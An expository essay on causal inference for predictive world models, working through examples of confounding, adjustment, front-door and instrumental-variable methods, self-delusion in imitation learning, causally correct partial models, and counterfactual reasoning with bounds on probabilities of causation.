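| B → C → A | A | A, B, C | A, C |
| C → A → B | A, B | B | A, B, C |
| C → B → A | A | A, B | A, B, C |

No two rows are the same, so the three interventions always identify the wiring. Two interventions may not be enough. For example, forcing A and then B to 0 gives the same results in the first row as in the fifth. The lottery from the proof would add a tenth row, in which a hidden coin controls all three lamps and forcing one of them off never affects the others.

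Choosing among nine wirings takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. For n variables, the number of such trees is nⁿ⁻¹, by Cayley's formula. Ten variables have a billion trees, so identifying the right one takes about 30 bits, roughly the information in four characters of plain text. A wiring diagram would supply those bits, but watching the lamps for any length of time supplies none of them.

The gap grows faster in Emadi's second construction, which has a root and two layers of m variables. Every variable in the upper layer copies the root. A variable in the lower layer is 1 if the root and all the upper variables connected to it are 1, and 0 otherwise. Again, all the variables are 0 together or 1 together, whichever of the m² possible connections exist. Forcing an upper variable to 0 also makes the lower variables connected to it 0, so m experiments reveal all the connections, and no series of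 experiments is guaranteed to reveal them in fewer. With m = 10, there are 21 variables, and observation leaves 100 bits unknown. If the connections are random, a learner that has only observations has at best one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of getting them all right.

Emadi chose these systems to make the gap large. Almost every member of each family has a large gap, but most real systems aren't much like either family, since their variables don't move in perfect lockstep. The gap shrinks to a constant, however many variables there are, if the noise terms are independent, the causal graph is known, and every combination of values has some chance of occurring. If the graph is unknown but the data satisfy faithfulness, which means that every independence in them follows from the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel, at most about log₂(n!) bits are missing, or 22 for ten variables. But Emadi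 also constructs systems in which hidden common causes leave n/2 bits missing even when the graph is known, including which pairs of variables share a hidden cause.

### Adjusting for a recorded cause

In many practical cases, observation plus some causal knowledge is enough. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill, and doctors give a drug to most of the severe patients but few of the mild ones.

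| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Share who get the drug | 90% | 10% |
| Recovery with the drug | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Recovery without the drug | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The drug helps both groups. But nine in ten of the patients who take it are severe, and nine in ten of those who don't are mild, so the hospital's overall figures point the other way:

P(recovery | drug) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.545

P(recovery | no drug) = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83

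As with smoking and exercise, one finds the effect by weighting the two groups by their shares of all patients, which is called adjustment:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.725

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

The drug seems to lower the chance of recovery by 28.5 percentage points, but it actually raises it by 17.5.

If nobody records severity, the data no longer determine the drug's effect. They fit a hospital where severity works as above, but also one where there is no hidden cause and the drug does harm. They still limit how large the effect can be. Of all patients, 27.25% took the drug and recovered. The half who didn't take it might all have recovered with it, or none of them might have, so giving it to everybody would produce a recovery rate between 27.25% and 77.25%. By the same reasoning, the recovery rate with no drug is between 41.5%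 and 91.5%. The drug's effect could therefore be anything from a loss of 64.25 percentage points to a gain of 35.75. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero.

Recording severity doesn't help unless we also know its place in the graph. Suppose the "severe" column describes the patients a week after treatment, and the drug itself makes people severely ill. The table could be exactly the same, but adjusting for severity would be a mistake because it would remove part of the drug's effect. The correct answers would be the raw figures, 0.545 and 0.83.

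Pearl's back-door criterion is a test for which variables to adjust for. None of them can be an effect of the treatment, and together they must block every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. They needn't include the common cause itself. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a hidden resistance to a disease helps patients survive and also gives most of those who have it high blood pressure. Doctors mainly give a drug to people with high blood pressure, and it helps resistant patients but harms the others. Among those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet only 25% would survive if everybody took it, and 40% would if nobody did. Adjusting for blood pressure gives exactly 25% and 40%, because resistance affects the doctors' choice only through blood pressure.

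### Getting round an unrecorded cause

Sometimes one can find an effect without recording or blocking the common cause. The front-door method does this by using a recorded variable on the path from cause to effect. In the usual example, which concerns the effect of smoking on cancer, that variable is the tar that smoking deposits in the lungs. The common cause is a hidden gene that may make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In the invented figures below, half of all people smoke, and 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs.

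| Risk of cancer | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 39% | 29% |
| Non-smokers | 21% | 11% |

Overall, smokers have a 38% risk and non-smokers 12%, but some of that difference may be due to the gene. To find the effect of tar, one adjusts for smoking, which gives a risk of (39 + 21) / 2 = 30% with tar and (29 + 11) / 2 = 20% without. Smoking raises the chance of having tar from 10% to 90%. If everybody smoked, the risk would be 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29%, and if nobody did, 21%. So smoking raises the risk by 8 points rather than 26, and the calculation never needed anybody's genes. In symbols, with z for tar,

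P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) P(x′)

This works only if smoking causes cancer entirely through tar, and if no unrecorded variable affects both smoking and tar, or both tar and cancer. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) notes that no study design can guarantee that tar and cancer have no hidden common cause. *Causal effects of intervening variables in settings with unmeasured confounding* (2023) says meaningful applications are scarce partly because researchers must measure something on every causal pathway. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) mentions one such application, a study of whether chronic pain raises mortality through opioid prescriptions.

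An instrument works from the other end. It is a variable that affects the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no causes with the outcome. *An introduction to instrumental variable assumptions, validation and estimation* gives random assignment in a trial as the ideal case. Suppose a hospital tosses a coin for each patient and gives a voucher for the drug to those who get heads. The voucher raises the share who take the drug from 30% to 70%, and the share who recover from 60% to 67%. If the drug has the same effect on everybody, one can divide the change in recovery by the change in drug-taking, a formula that *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* derives from a linear model:

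(0.67 − 0.60) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.175

This is the right answer for the hospital above, even though the drug helps severe patients by 30 points and mild ones by 5, because the figures assume the voucher persuades equal shares of both groups. If it persuaded only mild patients, the formula would give 5 points. Economists often prefer a weaker assumption called monotonicity, which is that the voucher doesn't discourage anyone from taking the drug. *Understanding the Assumptions Underlying Instrumental Variable Analyses* explains that the formula then gives the average effect among "compliers", the people who take the drug if and only if they get the voucher. Nobody can say exactly who these people are.

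Without such an extra assumption, an instrument gives only limits on the effect, and *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* warns that these are usually very wide. With the voucher, the range is at most 60 points wide instead of 100. Among patients with a voucher, the outcome with the drug is unknown only for the 30% who refuse it. Among those without a voucher, the outcome without the drug is unknown only for the 30% who take it. Alexander Balke and Pearl worked out the narrowest limits that such data allow. According to *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (2023), these were much narrower than earlier limits in their applications and simulations.

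Pearl's do-calculus determines which causal effects can be calculated from the available data when only the causal graph is known. Its three rules specify when one may ignore an observation, replace an intervention with an observation, or drop an intervention because it has no effect on the outcome. Adjustment and the front-door formula both follow from these rules, which can also identify some effects that neither method can. The rules are complete, which means that if they can't express an intervention's effect in terms of the available data, no other method can do so from the same graph and data.

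Assumptions about a model's equations and noise can settle more than a graph can. Ibeling and Icard mention that observation identifies every model in which there are no hidden common causes, the equations are linear, and the noise isn't Gaussian (bell-shaped). Dice show why the noise matters. If X is the roll of one die, and Y is X plus the roll of a second, independent die, then Y equals X plus noise that is independent of X. But X can't be written as a linear function of Y plus noise that is independent of Y. If Y is 12, X must be 6, whereas if Y is 7, X could be anything from 1 to 6, so the uncertainty about X depends on Y. If both rolls were Gaussian instead, an equation of this kind would work in both directions. The method is useful if there is good reason to believe the assumptions, but a hidden lottery that sets both numbers could also produce the dice table, or any other table.

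### What time order adds

A sequence seems to contain the information that the clerk's table lacks. If the barometer falls at noon and the storm breaks at six, the storm can't have caused the fall. So a model trained on sequences might be able to learn causal structure from the order of events.

The order in which lamps come on rules out many wirings. If lamp A always comes on just before B, and B just before C, then A must be the root and B must copy A. Only C's parent is in doubt, which leaves two of the nine wirings. Observation can't decide between them because A and B always agree, so nobody sees which one C follows when they differ. With ten lamps in a known order, 9! = 362,880 of the billion trees remain. The missing information falls from about 30 bits to about 18, and further observation can't reduce it.

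Knowing the variables' causal order would be enough to predict the effects of interventions if every combination of values sometimes occurred and the record left out no common causes. In the truncated factorisation, one could then condition each variable on everything earlier in the order instead of only its direct causes, and the factors would be exactly the probabilities that a sequence predictor learns from data in that order. One could set a variable to some value, let the predictor continue from there, and get the correct effect. Specifying an order for n variables takes log₂(n!) bits, which is why that many bits can be missing under faithfulness.

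But the order of events can't rule out hidden common causes, because they can come before everything in the record. The pressure drops before the barometer falls, and the storm comes last, so both the pressure model and the needle model fit this order. The lottery in the proof of the hierarchy theorem can also take place before the first item of any sequence. In the hospital example, a record that lists each patient's treatment before the outcome has the right order, but a predictor trained on it will still learn 0.545 and 0.83.

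A better version of the objection is that long sequences contain clues to the hidden cause. If the record includes nurses' notes from before treatment that clearly show how ill each patient was, we can adjust for the notes instead. But imperfect clues may not be enough. Suppose nurses write "severe" for 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, and the note otherwise has no connection with the treatment or the outcome. Adjusting for it gives recovery rates of about 0.575 with the drug and 0.783 without. The drug still appears to lower the recovery rate, by about 21 percentage points instead of 28.5.

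Several imperfect proxies for a hidden cause can be more informative than one. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) describes how two independent proxies can sometimes be used to work out how unreliable they are, and so to recover a treatment's effect exactly. But this requires a special calculation and assumptions about how the proxies relate to the other variables. A sequence predictor could learn all the associations used in the calculation, and its ordinary forecasts for treated patients could still never give the right answer about the treatment's effect.

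### Records that contain interventions

The hierarchy theorem applies to purely observational data, but many real records include experiments. A predictor can learn the effects of these experiments as associations if the records mark them, as the clerk's third column marked the coin-toss pushes. If the hospital puts half of its patients in a trial, decides by coin toss which of them get the drug, and marks their records "trial", the predictor will learn a recovery rate of 0.725 for trial patients who get the drug and 0.545 for other patients who get it.

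The mark has to show how someone chose the action, not just that they took it. Written accounts sometimes explain the choice, but logs of actions and results often don't.

Without the mark, the trial patients can't be told apart from the rest. Recovery is then 0.635 with the drug and 0.69 without. Neither rate answers a question a doctor would ask, and the drug still looks harmful even though half of the data come from a perfect experiment. With these figures, more than 62% of patients would have to be in the trial before the drug appeared to help.

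Unmarked interventions can still be detectable if they start at a particular time. If the hospital switched from doctors' choices to coin tosses on 1 March, a predictor that had the dates would learn 0.545 and 0.83 for February, and 0.725 and 0.55 for April. The change indicates that something about the hospital is different, but nobody could tell from the figures alone whether the doctors began to choose differently or the manufacturer improved the drug. Somebody would have to know what happened on 1 March to tell which pair gives the drug's effect.

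Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a limit on learning from observation alone. If two models fit all the observations but disagree about some share of the possible interventions, any learner with only observations will, in the worst case, be wrong about at least half that share, however much data it has. Experiments are most informative when the experimenter can choose them, and the paper also gives a procedure for choosing them. It starts with a set of candidate models that fit the observations. It then carries out an intervention on which the candidates disagree, discards those that predicted the result wrongly, and repeats this until the remaining candidates agree about every permitted intervention. If the true model was among the original candidates, the remaining candidates are right about all of those interventions, including the ones that nobody carried out.

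Khanzadeh and colleagues used this procedure to find out what their digit classifiers were responding to, and it needed an average of 13.6 edits per image. The guarantee depends on the starting set of candidates. When a classifier bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, the procedure could finish normally and give a worthless certificate. Twenty more random interventions exposed 69% of the bad certificates.

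## Planning with a predictive model and with a causal one

A planner compares actions before anybody takes them. For each candidate action it uses a model to calculate the expected result, and then it chooses the action with the best one:

a* = argmaxₐ Σ_y V(y) P(y | h, do(a))

Here h is the history observed so far, y is a possible result and V(y) is its value. A world model trained only to predict supplies P(y | h, a) instead, which is how often y followed in logged cases where the history was h and somebody took action a. The rest of the search stays the same, but it now leads to withholding the hospital's drug, whereas the search with interventional probabilities leads to giving it.

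A model's errors do more harm when a planner uses it to search over many actions. If a hundred actions are equally good, but the model overrates some and underrates others, the planner will pick the one the model overrates most. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* describes this as a known problem in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a world model and plans with it. Raising the model's average accuracy does not prevent severe errors on the actions the planner picks.

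### When prediction is as good as intervention

Let u stand for everything unrecorded that might affect the result. As before, the predictive and interventional probabilities differ only in the weights they give to u, which are P(u | h, a) for prediction and P(u | h) for intervention. Bayes' rule connects the weights:

P(u | h, a) = P(u | h) × P(a | h, u) / P(a | h)

The fraction measures how strongly the choice of action is evidence for u. If whoever chose the logged actions used only h, perhaps with some randomness unconnected to u, then P(a | h, u) = P(a | h), the fraction is 1, and the predictive model gives the right answer about interventions. This holds however strongly u affects the result. Choosing the action by coin toss is the simplest way to guarantee that u has no influence on it.

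The history h has to be the model's own input. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the condition in this form, and *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) applies it to cars.

Logs of people at work often break the condition, because people react to things the log doesn't record. A skipper watches the water as well as the recorded instruments, for example, whereas an autopilot that steers only by those instruments satisfies the condition. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down on icy roads, even where the ice is invisible. In a log of camera images and speeds, slow driving will correlate with ice. Even a complete log may not help if the model receives only the last few seconds of video, because anything the driver saw a minute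 ago and is still reacting to counts as part of u.

A log that covers too few actions causes a different failure. If an expert nearly always does the same thing in a given situation, a network can fit the log almost as well by ignoring the action. According to *AnyGoal* (2026), a model trained on such data may end up predicting behaviour, so that it returns the future that usually followed in the log, regardless of the action the planner enters. A model trained on a robot that always picks up a cup by the handle might predict a successful grasp even when the planner proposes closing the gripper in mid-air.

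Some robot systems don't compare actions at all. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) describes policies that generate a likely future, given how the demonstrators behaved, and then infer which action goes with it. These policies learn by imitation, which has its own causal problem.

### Self-delusion

The simplest way to turn a sequence predictor into an agent is to train it on records of an expert, have it predict the expert's next action, and take that action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can fail even when the predictor is perfect.

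In the smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The log doesn't record what the expert knew. Half of its entries read "box 1, prize" and half read "box 2, prize". A perfect predictor learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that a prize always follows.

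Now an imitator uses this predictor to act. Each box has probability ½, so it draws one at random, say box 1, and adds the choice to its history. The predictor treats that entry as it treated the expert's choices, as evidence about the prize:

P(prize in 1 | opened 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

It therefore predicts a prize with certainty, and would have done so for box 2 as well. Half the time there is a frog.

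The 1 in the numerator is the probability that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is there. It doesn't apply to the imitator, which chose without knowing where the prize was. Treating the choice as an intervention removes that factor, so the probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at ½, and so does the predicted chance of getting it. Ortega and colleagues' rule is that an agent should treat its observations as evidence and its actions as interventions, so it can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

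Applying the rule requires the causal graph, which can't be determined from the log alone. If a magician secretly put the prize into whichever box somebody opened, the log would look exactly the same, but one could correctly be certain that any box one opened would contain the prize.

The problem gets worse when choices repeat. Ortega and colleagues also used a bandit with five arms, in which the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator that doesn't know the best arm pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the probability that arm 3 is best falls from 1/5 to 1/13. If it treats the pull as evidence, the probability rises to 1/3, because an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best, and the missing payout only divides the odds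 by three. So the imitator becomes more confident that an arm is best each time it pulls it, whether or not the arm pays out.

Ortega and colleagues show twenty-round runs in which arm 1 was the best. In one, an imitator that treated its own pulls as observations pulled arm 3 nineteen times and collected five rewards. Another such imitator settled on arm 2, and a third found arm 1. All three imitators that treated their pulls as interventions were mostly pulling arm 1 by the last five rounds.

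A language model is in the imitator's position whenever it continues text that it wrote itself. The people who wrote its training data knew things that they didn't write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training data, a sentence naming Maxwell as the author was good evidence that he wrote the paper. The model now has such a sentence in its context, so it may treat its own guess as evidence when it makes later predictions. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the context reveals what the writer knew, and large when the rest of the context is uninformative or ambiguous.

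### Training on one's own actions

Ortega and colleagues remedy this by changing how the learner trains. A simulator draws the hidden fact, such as the position of the prize, and shows it to an expert but not to the learner. When it is time to act, the learner assigns a probability to each action, samples one and carries it out. The expert then reports what it would have done, and the learner's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. This is called the counterfactual error signal because the expert's action is never carried out. When the result arrives, the loss is −log of the probability the learner gave to that result, which is the ordinary factual signal.

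In the box game, the learner opens the wrong box half the time, so it learns from the factual signal that a prize follows half the time. The method works because its data satisfy the condition derived above. The learner chose every action in its history without knowing the hidden fact, so those actions carry no evidence about that fact.

The disadvantage is that an expert has to be available throughout training, because recordings of one are not enough. If the learner opens box 2 but the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would happen next. A recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help either, because the prize was in box 2 that time. Ortega and colleagues stress that more recordings would not solve this, and they leave learning from demonstrations alone as an open problem.

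Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, point out that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to Forward, an interactive imitation algorithm from 2010. They also connect self-delusion with "latching", the tendency of imitation-trained cars to repeat their last steering or braking action, which engineers had long noticed. In a bandit like the one above, they varied how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was wrong. Imitators trained only on the expert's data either matched the expert in the long run or kept pulling one arm indefinitely, and a small change in either error rate could switch them between the two outcomes. This is less surprising given that a failed pull doubles an arm's odds against any other when the feedback is wrong 25% of the time, but cuts them by a third when it is wrong 10% of the time. Learners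 that trained on their own behaviour matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

Later work has relaxed the need to consult an expert during training. Vuorio and colleagues first let the imitator explore by itself and train a network to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds. Since the imitator can't see the hidden fact, its actions can't reveal it. The network then fills in the hidden fact in the expert's recordings, and the imitator learns from the completed recordings. They tested this method on three simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander with two of its controls possibly swapped. In two of the tasks it matched a method that consults the expert during training, and in the third it came close. Vuorio and colleagues also prove that recordings alone are enough in principle if the hidden fact never changes within a recording and each recording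 is endless and includes every action in every state infinitely often. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the setting to hidden causes that vary over time, including some that the expert can't see.

Douglas and colleagues retrained a small transformer on its own attempts to open a padlock with fifteen switches. Ten settings of the code were always the same and five were random, but the experts in the original training data knew all fifteen. Before retraining, the model predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses at the five random settings. Retraining, with failures labelled as failures, mainly reduced this overconfidence. A measure of it fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while the success rate hardly changed, going from 16.3% to 17.1%.

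They also found that an agent can be misled about its own future choices. In a game of three rounds, a player plays a diamond or a heart in each round. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among games played at random, 1/8 are won with three diamonds and 1/4 are won after opening with a heart. A predictor trained on these games and conditioned on winning will therefore open with a heart with probability 2/3. But a player that can count on itself to play diamonds in the next two rounds should open with a diamond. Repeatedly retraining on the agent's own wins gradually corrects this. The chance of opening with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches 1.

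Feedback from the agent's own actions also seems to help full-sized language models. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that in simple decision tasks, models tend to choose actions that appear frequently in their context. Reinforcement learning cut the share of such choices from 70% to 35% in contexts with up to ten repetitions. The tendency to repeat frequent actions looks like latching, but a language model might also copy frequent words for reasons unrelated to hidden causes.

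### Agents that confound their own models

The missing information can be something the agent itself saw. Predicting every camera image is slow, so many agents plan with partial models, which predict only some quantities, such as rewards, from a planned series of actions. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) showed that such a model can badly mispredict the results of the agent's own plans.

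In their example, an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or walk into a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy is worth 1, hugging the grizzly −0.5, and running away 0. Suppose the agent has learned to hug 90% of teddies and only 10% of grizzlies, and that its model predicts the reward from the plan "go to the forest, then hug" without predicting which bear turns up. In the agent's experience, 90% of hugs involved a teddy, so the model gives the plan a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85. The true value of deciding in advance to hug is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. Even an agent that looks at the bear first can expect at most 0.5, so it should stay at home, but the model's overestimate leads it to choose the forest.

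Here u is the bear, which the agent saw before acting but which was not part of the model's input. Training the model on data from an agent that acts at random would correct the error, but random behaviour seldom reaches the interesting parts of a complicated environment. A model that predicted every observation would also be correct, but it would need far more computation.

Rezende and colleagues' solution is to give the model one small extra variable, z, which lies between what the agent knows and what it does. A convenient choice is the action the agent intended before an exploration rule occasionally replaced it with a random one. Given z, the executed action carries no further information about the bear, so z satisfies the back-door criterion:

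P(y | h, do(a)) = Σ_z P(z | h) P(y | h, z, a)

The agent intends to hug on half of its visits, and 90% of the bears on those visits are teddies, compared with 10% on the rest. The model learns that a hug is worth 0.85 when the agent intended one and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35 when it didn't. The average is 0.25, which is the correct value of hugging regardless of intention. The model can also evaluate the plan of following the intention, which is worth 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. Both values are below the 0.6 for staying at home, so the agent stays there. Without the occasional random actions, the agent would never hug a bear it meant to run from, and the model couldn't learn the value of doing so.

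Rezende and colleagues calculated what each model would learn from 500 randomly generated policies in the forest. The better the policy, the more the ordinary partial model overestimated what the agent could achieve, whereas the agent could always achieve the value the corrected model predicted. Agents also scored lower with the ordinary model in a small version of Pac-Man. In a 3D maze with food on a random side, the corrected model generated food in about half of its simulated visits, which is the correct rate.

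The corrected model can evaluate only plans that depend on the starting point, the actions and z. It remains correct when the policy changes, but Rezende and colleagues say it does not handle changes to the environment, such as more grizzlies in the forest.

### Replacing one mechanism

Causal structure has a second advantage when the environment changes. In Rezende and colleagues' general definition, an intervention replaces one or more factors in the product of probabilities with new ones. Fixing an action is one example, and a change in how some part of the world works is another. If each factor describes a separate mechanism, a planner can replace the factor whose mechanism changed and keep the rest.

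Suppose snow can make a train late, and a late train can make a passenger miss the ferry, so the graph is snow → late → missed. It snows on 20% of days. The train is late on 80% of snowy days and 10% of other days. The passenger misses the ferry 90% of the time when the train is late and 5% of the time when it isn't. The railway then buys snowploughs, and the train is late on only 30% of snowy days. The table factorises the joint distribution in two ways, before and after the change.

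| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **In causal order** | | |
| P(snow) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| P(late given snow) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| P(late given no snow) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| P(missed given late) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(missed given on time) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **In reverse order** | | |
| P(missed) | 0.254 | 0.169 |
| P(late given missed) | 0.850 | 0.746 |
| P(late given not missed) | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| P(snow given late) | 0.667 | 0.429 |
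| P(snow given on time) | 0.053 | 0.163 |

Only one number changes when the model is written in causal order, while all five change in reverse order. A predictor that goes straight from snow to missed ferries also has to change, because the probability of a missed ferry on a snowy day has fallen from 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73 to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305.

In a system this small, reuse saves only a moderate amount of data. Estimating the new figure from train arrivals takes about 50 snowy days, while counting missed ferries directly would take 70 to reach the same accuracy. The larger benefit is that the planner may not have to wait at all, because if the ploughs' makers have tested them on a similar line, it can enter 0.3 as the chance of a late train before the first snowfall. The planner can also combine changes that have never occurred together. If the ferry company promises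 to wait for late trains, and this reduces the chance of missing the ferry after a late train to 0.2, the figure for snowy days becomes 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.095. Ten mechanisms with two versions each can form 1,024 possible worlds, but the planner has only twenty versions to learn.

All this depends on having the right graph. If snow also blocks the road from the station to the harbour, then 0.9 is an average over snowy and clear days with late trains. The ploughs reduce the snowy share of late-train days from 67% to 43%, so the 0.9 would change and the planner would be wrong to reuse it.

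A sequence predictor that receives snow, train and ferry in that order learns exactly the numbers in the top half of the table. It has all the information it needs, but an ordinary network doesn't store each factor separately. Retraining it on the new snowy days may change its other predictions, and the loss doesn't specify which of them should stay the same.

### When prediction is enough

Many decisions need only a forecast, because the action doesn't affect the thing forecast. Suppose tying up a boat costs £15 and a storm does £40 of damage to an untied boat. When the barometer falls, the chance of a storm is 0.74 and the expected damage is £29.60, so the owner should tie up the boat. When it doesn't fall, the expected damage is £10.40, so she should leave the boat untied. The pressure model and the needle model from the first section give her the same advice, so she doesn't need to know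 which is right.

When actions do matter, the predictive model is still good enough if the log meets the condition, as it can in a simulator or when an agent collects its own data and gives its model all the information it used to choose its actions. Even a biased model can rank the actions correctly. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* notes that a model can support strong control if it is accurate only where accuracy matters for the task. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a partial model, did surprisingly well in Rezende and colleagues' tests with the bears. They attribute this partly to its correct estimate for the first action, which made the search less likely to go into the forest.

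A model-free agent doesn't predict the next state. It learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation, or simply which action to take. In *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024) argue that even this form of reinforcement learning is "intrinsically causal", because the policy or the reward estimates implicitly capture the consequences of actions. This is fair for an agent that learns from its own trials, since it chose its actions from what it observed and so automatically meets the condition. But it learns only the total effect on reward, without separating the mechanisms that produce it. An agent that has learned to catch an earlier train whenever it snows has no separate figure for snow's effect on the trains that it could update to account for the snowploughs, so it will keep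 getting up early until it has tried the later train often enough. A lift controller that serves the same building for thirty years rarely has to relearn in this way, and trial and error may well take less effort than building a causal model.

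## Working out what would have happened

Planning concerns actions that nobody has taken yet. Counterfactual questions, the third of Pearl's levels, concern cases that are already over, so one can use what happened as evidence about the circumstances. Pearl, in *Comment*, a reply from 2000 to the statistician Philip Dawid, gives Ohm's law as an example. Suppose somebody measures 12 volts across a resistor while it carries a current of 2 amps. What would the voltage have been at 3 amps? The computation has three steps:

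1. Infer the hidden quantities from what happened. Voltage is current times resistance, so the resistance must be 12 / 2 = 6 ohms.
2. Change the variable in question and leave the other equations alone. The current is now 3 amps, whatever would normally have determined it.
3. Recompute the outcome with the same hidden quantities. The voltage would have been 3 × 6 = 18 volts.

Steps 2 and 3 alone would predict the effect of an intervention. For a resistor picked blindly from a mixed box, they would give an average over all the resistances in the box. Step 1 makes the answer specific to the resistor that was picked.

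What happened usually reveals the hidden quantities only partly. Step 1 then uses Bayes' rule to give each possibility a probability, and the answer is an average over the possibilities that remain. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a way to automate this with a "twin network", which contains two copies of the causal graph, one for what happened and one for the imagined case, joined at the hidden variables they share.

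### Why the graph and its probabilities are not enough

Suppose that in a perfect, very large trial, 80% of patients recover with a drug and 50% recover without it. The graph has a single arrow, from drug to recovery. One patient took the drug and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? Pearl points out that a yes-or-no outcome can respond to a yes-or-no cause in only four ways, however complicated the hidden circumstances are. So there are four kinds of patient, and the table gives two mixtures of them that fit the trial.

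| Kind of patient | With the drug | Without it | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | Recovers | Doesn't | 30% | 50% |
| Harmed | Doesn't | Recovers | 0% | 20% |
| Recovers either way | Recovers | Recovers | 50% | 30% |
| Recovers neither way | Doesn't | Doesn't | 20% | 0% |

A patient who took the drug and recovered was either helped by it or would have recovered anyway. The chance that the drug helped is 30/80, or 37.5%, in mixture A and 50/80, or 62.5%, in mixture B, even though the graph and its probabilities are the same in both. A structural causal model distinguishes the mixtures because its equation specifies how each kind of patient responds and the distribution of its noise term gives the share of each kind.

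The answers can also be opposites, as in Nayebi's example of a fair coin and two actions. Nobody records that coin, U, and another fair coin, X, chooses the action. In the copying model, Y = U, and in the comparing model, Y is 1 exactly when X and U differ.

| X | U | Y in the copying model | Y in the comparing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

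In both models, each combination of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time. Forcing X to 0 or 1 still leaves Y equal to 1 half the time, and forcing Y has the same effect on X. We therefore can't tell the models apart by observing X and Y or by experimenting on them.

Suppose that X and Y both came out as 1. In the copying model, U must have been 1, so Y would still have been 1 if X had been 0. In the comparing model, U must have been 0, because the coins differed. If X had been 0, the coins would have matched, and Y would have been 0.

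Emadi builds larger systems from such pairs. Ten separate pairs, each of either kind, can form 1,024 different systems that give identical results in every experiment, so someone who knew all those results would still need 10 more bits of information to identify the system. If each of the ten outputs can depend on any selection of the ten inputs, they would need 100 bits.

### Bounds on the probability that X made the difference

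The drug trial still limits how many patients the drug can help. Let a be the share of patients it helps, b the share it harms and c the share who recover either way. The trial gives two equations:

a + c = 0.8 (recovery with the drug)

b + c = 0.5 (recovery without it)

Subtracting one from the other gives a − b = 0.3. Since b can't be negative, a is at least 0.3. Everyone whom the drug helps is also among the 50% who don't recover without it, so a is at most 0.5. Mixtures A and B reach these two limits, so the trial can't narrow them. In general, with x′ for the absence of x,

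max[0, P(y | do(x)) − P(y | do(x′))] ≤ a ≤ min[P(y | do(x)), 1 − P(y | do(x′))]

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call *a* the probability of necessity and sufficiency because it is the share of cases in which *x* is both needed and enough for *y*. For the two coins, *a* can range from 0, its value in the copying model, to 0.5, its value in the comparing model.

The probability of necessity is the chance that someone who took the drug and recovered would not have recovered without it. In a trial with random assignment, it is a / 0.8, which is between 37.5% and 62.5%. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that someone who didn't take the drug and didn't recover would have recovered with it. It is a / 0.5, which is between 60% and 100%.

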